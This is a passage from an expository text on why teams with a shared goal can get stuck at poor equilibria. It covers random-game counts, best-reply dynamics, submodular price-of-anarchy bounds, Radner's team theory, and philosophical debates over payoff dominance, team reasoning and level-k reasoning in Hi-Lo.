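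A designed game can have many more equilibria. If no two payoffs are equal, two joint actions that differ in only one player's action cannot both be equilibria. So for each of the $m^{n-1}$ ways to fix the other players' actions, at most one of player 1's $m$ actions gives an equilibrium. The largest possible number of equilibria is therefore $m^{n-1}$, which is 512 for ten players with two actions each. A game of that size has 512 equilibria if the payoff is positive whenever an even number of players choose the first action and negative otherwise. All but one of them are dominated.

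Common interest is itself a reason why there are so many. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, start with two players whose payoffs are independent. In each cell, with probability $p$, they then replace player 2's payoff with player 1's. With $K$ actions each, the expected number of pure equilibria is

$$p\,\frac{K^2}{2K-1} + (1-p).$$

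For $K = 100$ this is 1 when $p = 0$, about 6 when $p = 0.1$ and about 50 when $p = 1$. Shared payoffs make it easy to reach an equilibrium, though hard to know which one it will be. If players take turns giving their best replies, the chance that they reach an equilibrium approaches 1 as the table grows for any fixed $p$ above zero, whereas with independent payoffs it approaches 0.

### The chance that a dominated equilibrium exists

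An average of 1.8 equilibria does not tell us how often a three-by-three game has more than one. Roberts found the full distribution. The probability of exactly $k$ pure equilibria is

$$\binom{r}{k}\binom{c}{k}\,\frac{k\,(r-1)!\,(c-1)!}{(r+c-1)!}.$$

In a three-by-three game, the chances of one, two and three pure equilibria are 30, 60 and 10 per cent.

Roberts's proof counts groups of equilibria, which is quick for this small case. Two cells can both be equilibria only if they are in different rows and different columns, and then their rows and columns cover eight of the nine cells. The better cell must have the highest payoff of the eight, which has probability 1/8. The worse cell must have the highest payoff of the five in its own row and column, which has probability 1/5. There are 9 × 4 = 36 ways to choose a better and a worse cell, so the expected number of pairs of equilibria is 36/40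 = 0.9. For three equilibria, the best must also have the highest payoff in the whole table, so the probability for each choice is 1/9 × 1/8 × 1/5. There are again 36 choices, so the probability of three equilibria is 0.1. Since a game with three equilibria contains three pairs and a game with two contains one, the probability of exactly two is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for exactly one.

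A dominated pure equilibrium therefore exists in 70 per cent of three-by-three team games. In many of these, as in Hi-Lo, the only better joint actions are other equilibria. This happens when the equilibria have the two or three highest payoffs in the table. The second-highest payoff is outside the row and column of the highest with probability 4/8, and then both are equilibria. Only one other cell could be a third equilibrium. With probability 4/5 it is not one, and with probability 1/7 it has the third-highest payoff and is one. The equilibria have the top two or three payoffs with probability 1/2 × (4/5 + 1/7), or about 47 per cent. Subtracting this from 70 per cent leaves about 23 per cent of games in which an equilibrium pays less than some joint action that is not one.

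Larger tables almost certainly have a dominated equilibrium. The chance that a ten-by-ten game has only one pure equilibrium is about 1 in 9,200.

Mixed equilibria add to the total. Roberts considers games in which each payoff is many times larger than the next one down. In these games, each non-empty set of pure equilibria corresponds to exactly one equilibrium, in which the players mix over the rows and columns of that set. A game with $k$ pure equilibria therefore has $2^k - 1$ equilibria. A game with three pure equilibria has seven, and six of them are dominated.

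### Which equilibrium best replies reach

*Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies where a team ends up if it starts at a random cell and the two players take turns playing their best replies. Its results are for games with a large number $K$ of actions per player, which have about $K/2$ pure equilibria.

The players reach the best equilibrium with probability close to $e/K$, or about $2.7/K$. With $K = 100$ actions each, that is less than 3 per cent. Picking one of the equilibria at random would find the best with probability $2/K$, so the best replies help very little. Player 1 moves first, so only the starting column matters. One column contains the best equilibrium, and on average about one more leads player 1 directly to that equilibrium's row. On average, another half a column leads there one reply later,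 a sixth of a column two replies later, and so on, and $1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \dots = e$. The players reach each of the worst equilibria from little more than its own column, with probability about $1/K$.

The equilibrium where the players stop has an average rank of $(e - \tfrac52)K$, or about $0.22K$. With 100 actions, this is about the 22nd best of 50 equilibria.

The equilibria of a random game tend to rank near the top of the table. Half of them are among the best $0.35K$ of all $K^2$ joint actions, and the worst is very likely to be among about the best $K \ln K$. The formulas of Collevecchio and colleagues imply that half of all starting cells lead to one of the best $0.26K$ joint actions, so with 100 actions each, the typical end point is about the 26th best of 10,000.

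Whether the 26th best is good enough depends on how the payoffs are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its payoff is about 0.997. Roberts also considers heavy-tailed distributions, where the chance of a payoff above $x$ falls only in proportion to $1/x$. The highest payoff is then typically twice the second highest, and the 26th highest is typically about 3 per cent of the highest. The number of equilibria is the same in both cases, so it does not determine how much is lost at a poor equilibrium.

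Sequences of best replies do little to find the best equilibrium, partly because they stop so soon. In Karelas and colleagues' model, each reply must beat every payoff in the rows and columns that the players have already looked through, so long paths are unlikely. When each player has $K$ actions, the expected number of paths of $k$ best replies is about $2K/k!$. With a million actions each, this is about 5.5 paths of nine replies and 0.55 of ten, so the longest path in a table with a trillion cells is likely to have only nine or ten replies.

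The pattern is similar with many players. *Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games* (Durand and Gaujal, 2016) shows that $N$ players who take turns giving best replies visit only about $\log N$ joint actions, plus a small constant, before they stop. For 1,000 players, $\log N$ is about 6.9.

All of this assumes that when one player changes action, the new payoff is unrelated to the old one. In real tasks the two are usually related. If a mover carrying one end of a piano steps slightly to the left, the result is usually slightly better or slightly worse. At the extreme, when the payoff is a sum of separate contributions, each player can find their own best action without regard to the others, and every equilibrium is optimal however many players there are. Other tasks are harder than random ones. In the climbing game, one −30 is in the same row as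 the best payoff and the other is in the same column, and random tables rarely place the worst payoffs this way.

Measurements in biology are also mixed. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of nine positions in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*, which found many peaks but also many rising paths to the high ones. Another study examined the 15 mutations that separate the original form of the virus behind COVID-19 from the Omicron variant. The mutations could have occurred in 15! orders, about 1.3 trillion, and none of these orders strengthened the virus's binding to human cells at every step. (The researchers suspect that Omicron spread by evading immunity, so binding strength may be the wrong measure of fitness.) A count of equilibria in random games is evidence that dominated equilibria can arise without special design, but it cannot predict how often a particular team will get stuck in one.

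### When an equilibrium must reach half of the optimum

Garrido-Merchán's one-step game showed that a team's loss can be unlimited if nothing is assumed about the payoffs. Computer scientists measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which Ferguson and colleagues define as the payoff of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest payoff. The ratio makes sense only if no payoff is negative and zero has a real meaning, such as "the team achieves nothing". Adding 1,000 to every payoff would leave the players' choices unchanged but bring the ratio close to 1.

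A guarantee is possible when the players' contributions add up in a particular way. Suppose each player picks one contribution from a list, and the common payoff $u$ depends on the set of contributions that the team makes. Assume that

- the payoff is never negative,
- adding a contribution never lowers the payoff, and
- a contribution adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one that it contains.

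The last condition is called submodularity, or diminishing returns. For example, suppose two rangers watch a park for fires. Ranger 1 can watch area A or area B, and ranger 2 can watch area A or area C. Areas A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 1, and a second ranger in the same area adds nothing.

| Ranger 1 \ Ranger 2 | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | **11** |
| B | **19** | 10 |

The rangers could get 19 but may settle at 11, because either ranger would lower the payoff by moving alone. The ratio of 11 to 19 is about 0.58. If area B were worth almost 10 and area C almost nothing, the ratio would be close to 1/2, and it can never be below 1/2.

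*Proposition 5. If the common payoff meets these three conditions, every equilibrium pays at least half of the highest payoff.*

Let $S = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ be the contributions at an equilibrium and $O = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ those at a best joint action. Write $S_{-i}$ for $S$ without player $i$'s contribution, and imagine that the team could make all the contributions in $S$ and $O$ at once. Then

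$$\begin{aligned}
u(O) &\le u(S \cup O) \\
&\le u(S) + \sum_i \big[u(S_{-i} \cup \{o_i\}) - u(S_{-i})\big] \\
&\le u(S) + \sum_i \big[u(S) - u(S_{-i})\big] \\
&\le 2\,u(S).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because extra contributions never lower $u$. The second follows from adding the contributions in $O$ to $S$ one at a time, since by diminishing returns each adds no more than it would add to the smaller set $S_{-i}$. The third holds because player $i$ cannot gain at equilibrium by switching from $s_i$ to $o_i$. The last follows from building up $S$ one contribution at a time. By diminishing returns, $s_i$ adds at most as much to everyone else's contributions as it added when it joined, and the amounts added at each step sum to at most $u(S)$. The same steps work on average for mixed strategies.

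*Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) states a version of this result that Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 for players with separate payoffs. His theorem requires that the players' payoffs add up to no more than the social payoff. A team game breaks this requirement, because $n$ players who each receive $u$ have a total of $nu$. But giving each player only what they add, $u(S) - u(S_{-i})$, leaves the equilibria unchanged, because the subtracted part does not depend on player $i$'s own choice. The new payoffs add up to at most $u(S)$, so Vetta's theorem applies.

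The guarantee improves if contributions overlap less. Liu and colleagues define the curvature $\kappa$, which is roughly the largest share of its stand-alone value that a contribution can lose when others contribute too. Every equilibrium then achieves at least $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the optimum. If contributions lose no value, $\kappa = 0$ and every equilibrium is optimal. In the rangers' game $\kappa = 1$, since watching area A is worth nothing if someone else already watches it. If the players form separate groups and each group chooses jointly, the bound depends on a curvature for the groups and is at least as good.

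Hi-Lo does not meet the conditions because its returns increase. Playing High is worth nothing alone and 2 when the other player also plays High. An equilibrium loses at most half of the best payoff when players mainly get in each other's way, but the loss has no such limit when players need each other.

### What robustness to groups guarantees

A $k$-strong equilibrium can still be far worse than the best joint action, as in the ten-robot example, but there is a limit on how much worse it can be when the payoff has more structure. In distributed constraint optimisation, a branch of computer science in which each agent controls one variable, the team's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few agents. Researchers in this field call a $k$-strong equilibrium $k$-optimal.

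Suppose each term depends on at most two agents and is never negative. Let $a$ be a $k$-optimal joint action with $k \ge 2$, and let $a^*$ be the best one. Choose a group of $k$ agents at random and let them switch to their actions in $a^*$. For any two agents,

- both switch with probability $\dfrac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}$, and their term takes its value at $a^*$;
- neither switches with probability $\dfrac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}$, and their term keeps its value at $a$;
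- otherwise their term could be anything, but it is at least 0.

No group can raise the payoff above $u(a)$, so the average over groups cannot exceed $u(a)$ either:

$$u(a) \ge \frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}\,u(a^*) + \frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}\,u(a).$$

Solving for $u(a)$ gives

$$u(a) \ge \frac{k-1}{2n-k-1}\,u(a^*).$$

For ten agents, the guaranteed share of the optimum is:

| Largest group $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
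|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share | 0 | 6% | 12.5% | 29% | 80% | 100% |

An ordinary equilibrium, with $k = 1$, has no payoff guarantee, even with this structure. For example, Hi-Lo has a single non-negative term for two players, and its equilibrium where both choose Low can have an arbitrarily small payoff. There is some guarantee when pairs can act together, but it grows slowly with group size until the groups include most of the team.

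Ferguson and colleagues use the same averaging step for a wider class of games. Suppose that, for some group size of at most $k$, when groups of that size switch from any joint action $a$ to their actions in any other joint action $a'$, the payoff averages at least $\lambda u(a') - \mu u(a)$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are non-negative. Then every $k$-strong equilibrium has a payoff of at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the optimum. Every game with non-negative payoffs meets the condition with $\lambda = \mu = 0$, but this gives a guarantee of zero, so the difficulty is finding numbers that give a better one. For problems in which agents share out a set of resources, Ferguson and colleagues find the exact guarantee for each $k$ by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

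### Team theory and person-by-person optimality

Economists met the same problem in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s on. In this theory, a team is a group of people who share a goal but have different information, such as the sales offices of one company. Each member follows a decision rule, or policy. A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set gives a higher expected payoff. It is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) point out in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* that person-by-person optimality is the same as Nash equilibrium in a team game, and is weaker than team optimality.

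Radner showed in 1962 that every person-by-person optimal set of rules is team-optimal if the actions are numbers that the members can vary continuously, the payoff is concave and differentiable in all the actions together, and some technical conditions on the expected values hold. Concave means that the payoff halfway between two joint actions is at least the average of their payoffs.

The proof is easiest when there is no private information. Let $x$ be an equilibrium and $y$ any other joint action. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

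$$u(y) \le u(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(y_i - x_i).$$

Each term of the sum is the rate at which the payoff changes when player $i$ alone starts to move towards $y_i$. At an equilibrium none of these rates is positive, so $u(y) \le u(x)$. Because the payoff is differentiable, the effect of a small joint move is the sum of the effects of each player's separate move. If no player can improve the payoff by taking a small step alone, the players can't improve it by taking small steps together.

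Concavity is not enough without this property. Suppose one worker makes $x$ left shoes and another makes $y$ right shoes, each up to a limit of 1, and the payoff is the number of pairs, $u = \min(x, y)$, which is concave. When $x = y$, neither worker gains by making more, since the extra shoes would have no match, and either would lose by making fewer. So every joint action with $x = y$ is an equilibrium, including (0, 0), with payoff 0, and (0.5, 0.5), with half the maximum payoff. The equilibrium (0.5, 0.5) is also worse than (0.9, 0.8), which has payoff 0.8 but is not an equilibrium because the second worker would gain by making more. The function has a kink along the line $x = y$, where the payoff rises only if both workers make more.

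Smooth out the kink and the trap disappears, even if mismatches are expensive. Let

$$u = x + y - 10(x - y)^2$$

with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. If both start at 0, player 1's best reply is 0.05, player 2's best reply to that is 0.1, and they continue in steps of this kind until they reach the optimum (1, 1) after 21 moves. If each player may choose only 0 or 1, the same formula gives 0 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 1) and −9 when they differ, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. The players are stuck there only because they cannot take a small step.

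Mixed strategies do not restore Radner's condition. They make the expected payoff a differentiable function of the players' probabilities, but this function is generally not concave. In Hi-Lo, if both players choose High with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $3p^2 - 2p + 1$, which is convex.

### Two rescuers with private signals

A choice between two doors is not continuous either, so Radner's theorem does not help the two rescuers, whose private signals are each correct 80 per cent of the time. Take the version in which they score −20 for splitting up, against 10 for both entering the right door and −10 for both entering the wrong one. A decision rule can follow the signal, always choose left, always choose right, or do the opposite of the signal. The table gives the expected payoffs:

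| | Follow | Left | Right | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | **−0.4** | −7 | −7 | −13.6 |
| Left | −7 | **0** | −20 | −13 |
| Right | −7 | −20 | **0** | −13 |
| Opposite | −13.6 | −13 | −13 | **−12.4** |

When both follow their signals, both are right 64 per cent of the time, both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, and one is right and the other wrong 32 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is 6.4 − 0.4 − 6.4 = −0.4.

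Following the signals is an equilibrium, although agreeing on a door in advance has a higher expected payoff. This can be checked by fixing one member's rule and finding the other's best choice for each observation separately, as *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) does for another two-member team. Suppose rescuer 2 follows their own signal and rescuer 1's signal points left. If rescuer 1 goes left, the expected payoff is −0.4. If rescuer 1 goes right, the two split up 68 per cent of the time and are otherwise as likely to be right as wrong, so the expected payoff is −13.6. By symmetry, rescuer 1 does better going right when the signal points right. Neither rescuer can gain by ignoring their signal while the other follows theirs.

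In the worst equilibrium, both do the opposite of their signals. Each expects the other to enter the door that the signals suggest is wrong, and entering different doors gives a lower payoff than entering the wrong door together. The payoff of this equilibrium is −12.4, which is lower than the −7 they get if one follows the signal and the other always goes left, even though that pair of rules is not an equilibrium.

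Which equilibrium is worse depends on the penalty $P$, the payoff for splitting up. Following the signals gives $6 + 0.32P$ and agreeing on a door gives 0. Both are equilibria for any $P$ below −6. Following the signals is better when $P$ is above −18.75, and agreeing on a door is better below that. As $P$ falls further, the loss from following the signals grows without limit.

When $P = -20$, no rule that uses only private signals can average more than 0. If the rescuers could compare signals before choosing, they would average 6 by entering the indicated door together when the signals agree and either door together when they disagree.

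## Arguments about whether rational players must choose the best equilibrium

A team may stop at a poor equilibrium because it started in the wrong place or because nobody could see the whole payoff table. Neither reason seems to apply to rational players who can see the whole table. In Hi-Lo, both players get 2 if they choose High, 1 if they choose Low and 0 if they choose differently. The standard assumptions of game theory do not imply that both should choose High, although nearly everyone who looks at the game thinks they should, and in experiments nearly everyone does. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of game in 1960, and economists and philosophers still disagree about what the theory lacks.

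### The regress

The standard assumptions are that each player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Suppose player 1 looks for a reason to choose High. High is the best reply if player 2 chooses High, and player 2 will choose High if player 2 expects player 1 to choose it. Player 1 therefore has to work out what player 2 expects player 1 to do, which leads back to the original question of what player 1 has reason to do. Repeating the reasoning only adds another condition, so it never gives player 1 an unconditional reason to choose High.

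Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, conclude that no series of valid steps leads perfectly rational players to choose High. The most one can say for High is that if both players expected it, both would be right to choose it, and the same is true of Low. Both players prefer the result of choosing High, but none of the standard assumptions connects this shared preference with what either should expect.

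If player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose High with probability $p$, player 1 expects $2p$ from High and $1-p$ from Low. High is therefore better whenever $p$ is above 1/3, which is also the probability with which each player chooses High in the game's third, mixed equilibrium. This threshold is low, but a rational player can still believe that $p$ is below it. A player who puts $p$ at 1/4 expects 0.5 from High and 0.75 from Low, and would be irrational to choose High.

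Karpus and Radzvilas (2017) point out in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* that the standard assumptions do not even guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium. Player 1 may choose High, believing that player 2 expects High and will choose it, while player 2 chooses Low, believing that player 1 expects Low and will choose it. Neither has reasoned incorrectly, but they get 0.

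John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern argued, in reasoning that Gold and Colman restate, that if rationality singled out exactly one combination of choices, that combination would have to be an equilibrium. Rational players could predict each other's choices, and a player whose predicted choice was not a best reply would change it. But (Low, Low) and (High, High) are both equilibria, so the argument does not rule out either one.

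### Why goodwill is not enough

Selfishness does not explain why players might fail to choose the best equilibrium. Suppose each player gives weight $\lambda$ to their own payoff $x_i$ and the remaining weight to the other's payoff $x_j$, so that they maximise $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$. In a team game $x_i = x_j$, so this sum equals $x_i$ for every $\lambda$, and the players face the same payoffs however selfish they are.

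In other games altruism can remove a bad equilibrium. The Stag Hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Aumann's version, with player 1's payoff first, is:

| Stag Hunt | C (stag) | D (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| C (stag) | **9, 9** | 0, 8 |
| D (hare) | 8, 0 | **7, 7** |

Both marked cells are equilibria. Suppose each hunter cares only about the other's payoff. If the partner hunts stag, C gives the partner 9 and D gives 0. If the partner hunts hare, C gives the partner 8 and D gives 7. C is better either way, so only the equilibrium where both hunt stag remains. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) study this exchange of motives, called Berge equilibrium, in *Mutual support in games*. It selects the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt but leaves both pure equilibria of Hi-Lo in place. Maximising the sum of the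 players' payoffs doesn't eliminate either one, because it only doubles every number in the Hi-Lo table.

### Whiff and Poof

Moral philosophers met the same difficulty in act-utilitarianism, the theory that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines a world with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. The numbers are the value of the whole state of the world:

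| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | **10** | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | **6** |

Suppose neither pushes. Given that Poof did not push, Whiff would have lowered the total from 6 to 0 by pushing, so Whiff did the right thing. The same goes for Poof. Each has done everything act-utilitarianism requires, and together they have produced 6 instead of 10.

This objection is stronger than the regress because it does not depend on what the agents can work out. Regan judges what people actually do, whatever they believed, and finds that everyone can comply perfectly with act-utilitarianism and still produce a poor result. He calls the theory "indeterminate" for this reason. Both agents also comply if they both push, as Proposition 1 suggests, so full compliance is always compatible with the best result but does not ensure it.

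One defence is that two rational agents of goodwill would obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued this way about a similar case. Regan agrees that this is obvious in some sense, but replies that it does not follow from the act-utilitarian principle, since neither agent violates that principle when neither pushes. Another defence is that whatever is right for Whiff must be right for Poof by symmetry, and if they must act alike, they should both push. Regan answers with a game in which two pushes are worth 3, exactly one push is worth 4 and no pushes are worth 0. Agents who must act alike should both push and get 3. But either could have raised the result to 4 by not pushing, so neither has done what act-utilitarianism requires.

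Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, agents should first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. Whiff and Poof should both push if Poof is willing, but if Poof is unwilling and will not push, Whiff should not push either. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed an earlier proposal of this kind as circular or self-contradictory. The worry is that Whiff must find out whether Poof is a co-operator, but being a co-operator seems to involve having found out the same about Whiff. Regan argues in two of his hardest chapters that the idea is logically sound.

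### Payoff dominance as a principle of rationality

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. In their 1988 book they added an axiom, the payoff-dominance principle, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other equilibrium.

There is a good case for requiring rational players to choose the best equilibrium. Best-reply reasoning does not select between the equilibria of Hi-Lo, so any theory that selects one must add a further principle. This requirement is a modest addition because it applies only when all players prefer the same equilibrium. An agreement to play that equilibrium also seems to need no enforcement, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. Harsanyi and Selten thought that safety should matter only when players are unsure what others will do, and that players are not unsure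 when a single equilibrium is best for everyone.

One objection to the payoff-dominance axiom is that it assumes, rather than explains, that rational players would have no doubt about choosing the best equilibrium. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, describes payoff dominance as an extra assumption that theorists include only to select an equilibrium. According to Colman and colleagues, Harsanyi and Selten adopted it "only provisionally and reluctantly".

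A defender of the payoff-dominance principle can answer that every theory of rationality needs axioms. But the principle is about both players' choices at once, whereas one player can maximise expected payoff whatever the other does. A player who accepts the principle has no reason to act on it unless the partner is likely to accept it too. If both accept it and this is common knowledge, each expects the other to choose High, so High is the best reply. The principle is therefore a claim about what rational players can expect of each other, which is the question the regress left open.

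Some philosophers and economists think that individual rationality is enough to justify choosing the best equilibrium. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, says that Gauthier took this view of Hi-Lo in 1975, though Sugden finds that Gauthier's later theory of cooperation has much in common with the accounts Gauthier had opposed. A short comment, *Coordination and cooperation* (2003), also defends a version of the "Principle of Coordination" on individualistic grounds. Any such defence has to explain why players expect each other to choose High without assuming that expectation.

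Harsanyi himself gave up the principle in 1995, but for a different reason. Aumann had argued in 1990 that an agreement to play the best equilibrium is not always self-enforcing. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who intends to hunt stag wants the other to hunt stag too, since that brings 9 instead of 0. But a hunter who intends to chase hares also wants the other to hunt stag, since that brings 8 instead of 7. Both would promise to hunt stag, so the promise is not evidence of what the speaker will do. Harsanyi's *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) instead measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable.

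Aumann's argument does not apply to Hi-Lo. A player who intends to choose Low wants the partner to choose Low too, since a mismatch gives both players nothing, and so has no reason to say "High". The same holds at any equilibrium of a two-player team game where a change by either player alone lowers the shared payoff, because a player who intends to stay at the equilibrium loses if the partner leaves it. The argument that persuaded Harsanyi therefore does not count against payoff dominance in such games, and the remaining objection is that payoff dominance assumes the answer.

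Even an honest conversation would not prove that rational players must choose the best equilibrium. Regan supposes that Whiff and Poof agree to push. Each does the best thing given what the other does if both keep the agreement, and also if both break it. Talking gives each a reason to expect the other to push, but the worse equilibrium, in which neither pushes, still exists.

The idea that players choose High because it stands out has a similar problem. Schelling showed that people are good at coordinating on such "focal points", and (High, High) is one. But the philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that players have no reason to do their part in an outcome just because it stands out. In the theory of virtual bargaining, players choose what they would have agreed on if they could have negotiated. Gold and Colman reply that a hypothetical bargain gives neither player rational grounds to expect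 the other to keep it.

### Team reasoning

Under a more radical proposal, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out the best joint action and does their part in it. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, and Robert Sugden developed the best-known versions of this idea. Regan's co-operators are among its forerunners.

Gold and Sugden write the reasoning out as an argument with explicit premises. Slightly simplified, it runs:

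1. I am a member of this team.
2. It is common knowledge in the team that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the team's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one joint action gives a higher payoff than every other.
5. Therefore, I should choose my part in that joint action.

A player who identifies with a team thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective. In Hi-Lo, this reasoning leads to High without a regress, because the team compares joint outcomes and a player can tell which is best without first predicting the partner's choice. Changing the payoffs cannot have the same effect, because a player who adopts the team's goals but still reasons alone faces the same Hi-Lo table as before.

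Some people find the idea of a group agent incoherent, since wanting and choosing happen in individual minds. Gold and Sugden answer that they make no claim about what groups are. They describe a way of reasoning that an individual can use, and they judge it like ordinary practical reasoning, by whether it tends to bring success by the reasoner's own standard. If "I want the first outcome most, so I should choose the action that leads to it" is valid for one person, they see no reason why the same inference with "we" should be invalid for two.

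A critic can accept the inference but object that it shows what the pair should do, when the question was what player 1 should do. Gold and Colman reply that instrumental reasoning, which finds the best means to given ends, always presupposes an agent who has those ends. Standard game theory assumes, without argument, that this agent is the individual. The fact that individuals make the choices does not justify that assumption. Strictly, the chooser is a person at a particular moment, whose preferences can conflict with that person's long-term ones, yet few would conclude that the momentary preferences should always prevail.

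This reply gives the two kinds of reasoning equal standing, but it does not show that anyone ought to switch from one to the other. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should settle which unit ought to act. Bacharach saw identifying with a team as a psychological process rather than a choice that could be rational or irrational. Sugden thinks that people may choose to reason as a team, but that rationality does not require them to. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can find a principle of instrumental rationality that requires team reasoning, and suggest looking to ethics instead. Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* argues on ethical grounds that utilitarians should accept both individual reasons and team reasons as fundamental. The argument for team reasoning therefore shows only that High is the rational choice for players who identify with the team and have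 common knowledge that they do.

In a team game, no player has to sacrifice anything to satisfy the condition. If player 1 reasons as an individual but knows that player 2 will reason as a team member and choose High, player 1's best reply is also High. Player 1 needs confidence that player 2 will choose High, which common knowledge of identification provides by assumption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching to team reasoning matters much more, because a player who knows that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

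### When a partner may not reason as a team member

Real players can seldom be sure that a partner identifies with the team. Bacharach therefore gave each player a probability $\omega$ of identifying with it. Players who identify follow the plan that gives the team the highest expected payoff, allowing for the chance that someone does not identify and follows no plan.

Hi-Lo shows what this involves. Suppose players who do not identify choose High with probability $h$. If those who identify choose High, each player chooses High with overall probability $\omega + (1-\omega)h$. If they choose Low, the probability is $(1-\omega)h$. When both choose High with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $3p^2 - 2p + 1$, and comparing the two cases shows that High is the better plan when

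$$\omega + 2(1-\omega)h > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the others choose High more than a third of the time, team reasoners should choose High however rare they are. If the others always choose Low, team reasoners should choose High only when $\omega$ is above 2/3. So Low can be the team's best plan when team reasoners are confident enough that the others will choose Low.

Sugden's version is more cautious, because he thinks team reasoning should never leave a player worse off. His players need assurance that the others will also reason as a team, perhaps from a public announcement or an established convention. Gold and Colman show the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A Bacharach team that adds up payoffs values one-sided cooperation at 5 and joint defection at 2, so a member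 cooperates and gets 0 even when the other player is certain to defect, whereas Sugden's players would not cooperate in that case.

His later theory no longer yields the result that made team reasoning attractive in Hi-Lo. It requires only that an outcome leave each player better off than the payoff they could guarantee themselves alone, which in Hi-Lo is 0 if they use pure strategies. Karpus and Radzvilas point out that every equilibrium of Hi-Lo meets this requirement, so a convention of choosing Low counts as a success.

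Team reasoners may also fail to persist where most people behave differently. Amadae and Lempert (2015), in *The long-term viability of team reasoning*, model a population of two types. Team reasoners always choose High in Hi-Lo and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while individual reasoners always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and choose High in Hi-Lo with a fixed probability. Pairs and games are drawn at random, and the type that earns more grows. In one numerical case, where individual reasoners choose High half the time, they take over if fewer than half of the games are Hi-Lo, and team reasoners take over if more than 80 per cent are. Between those levels, the outcome depends on the starting mix. But if individual reasoners choose High rarely enough, a few team reasoners can never spread, even if every game is Hi-Lo, because they mostly meet people who choose Low. With payoffs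 of 2, 1 and 0, this happens when individual reasoners choose High less than a third of the time, the same threshold as in the regress.

### Bounded reasoning

Level-*k* theories also offer a much simpler explanation of why people choose High. They assume that players think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random or by some simple rule, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Against a partner who chooses at random, High has an expected payoff of 1 and Low has 1/2, so level-1 players choose High, and so do players at every higher level.

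This argument looks fallacious as an account of rational choice. If it were sound, the partner would use it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that the partner was equally likely to choose either. The contradiction does little harm in Hi-Lo because the payoffs happen to make High the best reply both to a partner who is equally likely to choose either and to one who is certain to choose High.

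Regan gives a variant of Whiff and Poof in which best replies to a random partner no longer lead to the best equilibrium. The only change is that the result is worth 5 instead of 0 if Whiff pushes and Poof does not. Against a random partner, Whiff should push, for an expected 7.5 instead of 3, and Poof should not push, for an expected 5.5 instead of 5. They get 5, and their joint action is not an equilibrium. At level 2, Whiff replies to a partner who does not push by not pushing, and Poof replies to a partner who pushes by pushing, so they get 0. At level 3 they get 5 again, and the results keep alternating between 0 and 5 at every higher level, so more reasoning does not help them.

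In the climbing game, where the best equilibrium (a, a) pays 11, thinking further improves the result but leads to the wrong equilibrium:

| Level of both players | Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses | Common payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | 5 |
| 2 | b | c | 6 |
| 3 or higher | b | b | 7 |

Because of the losses of 30, action a does very badly against a random partner, and no later step of reasoning leads players to choose it. So level-*k* reasoning explains the choice of High but gives no general reason to expect the best equilibrium.

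Gold and Sugden also object that Hi-Lo is about as simple as a game can be, and that it seems wrong to need imperfect reasoning to explain why people get it right. One possible reply is that common knowledge of perfect rationality is a highly unrealistic assumption, so a theory is no worse for needing it to fail a little. But a small failure is not enough to make High the better reply. If a partner chooses Low when thinking and tosses a coin otherwise, High is better only if the partner tosses the coin more than two-thirds of the time.

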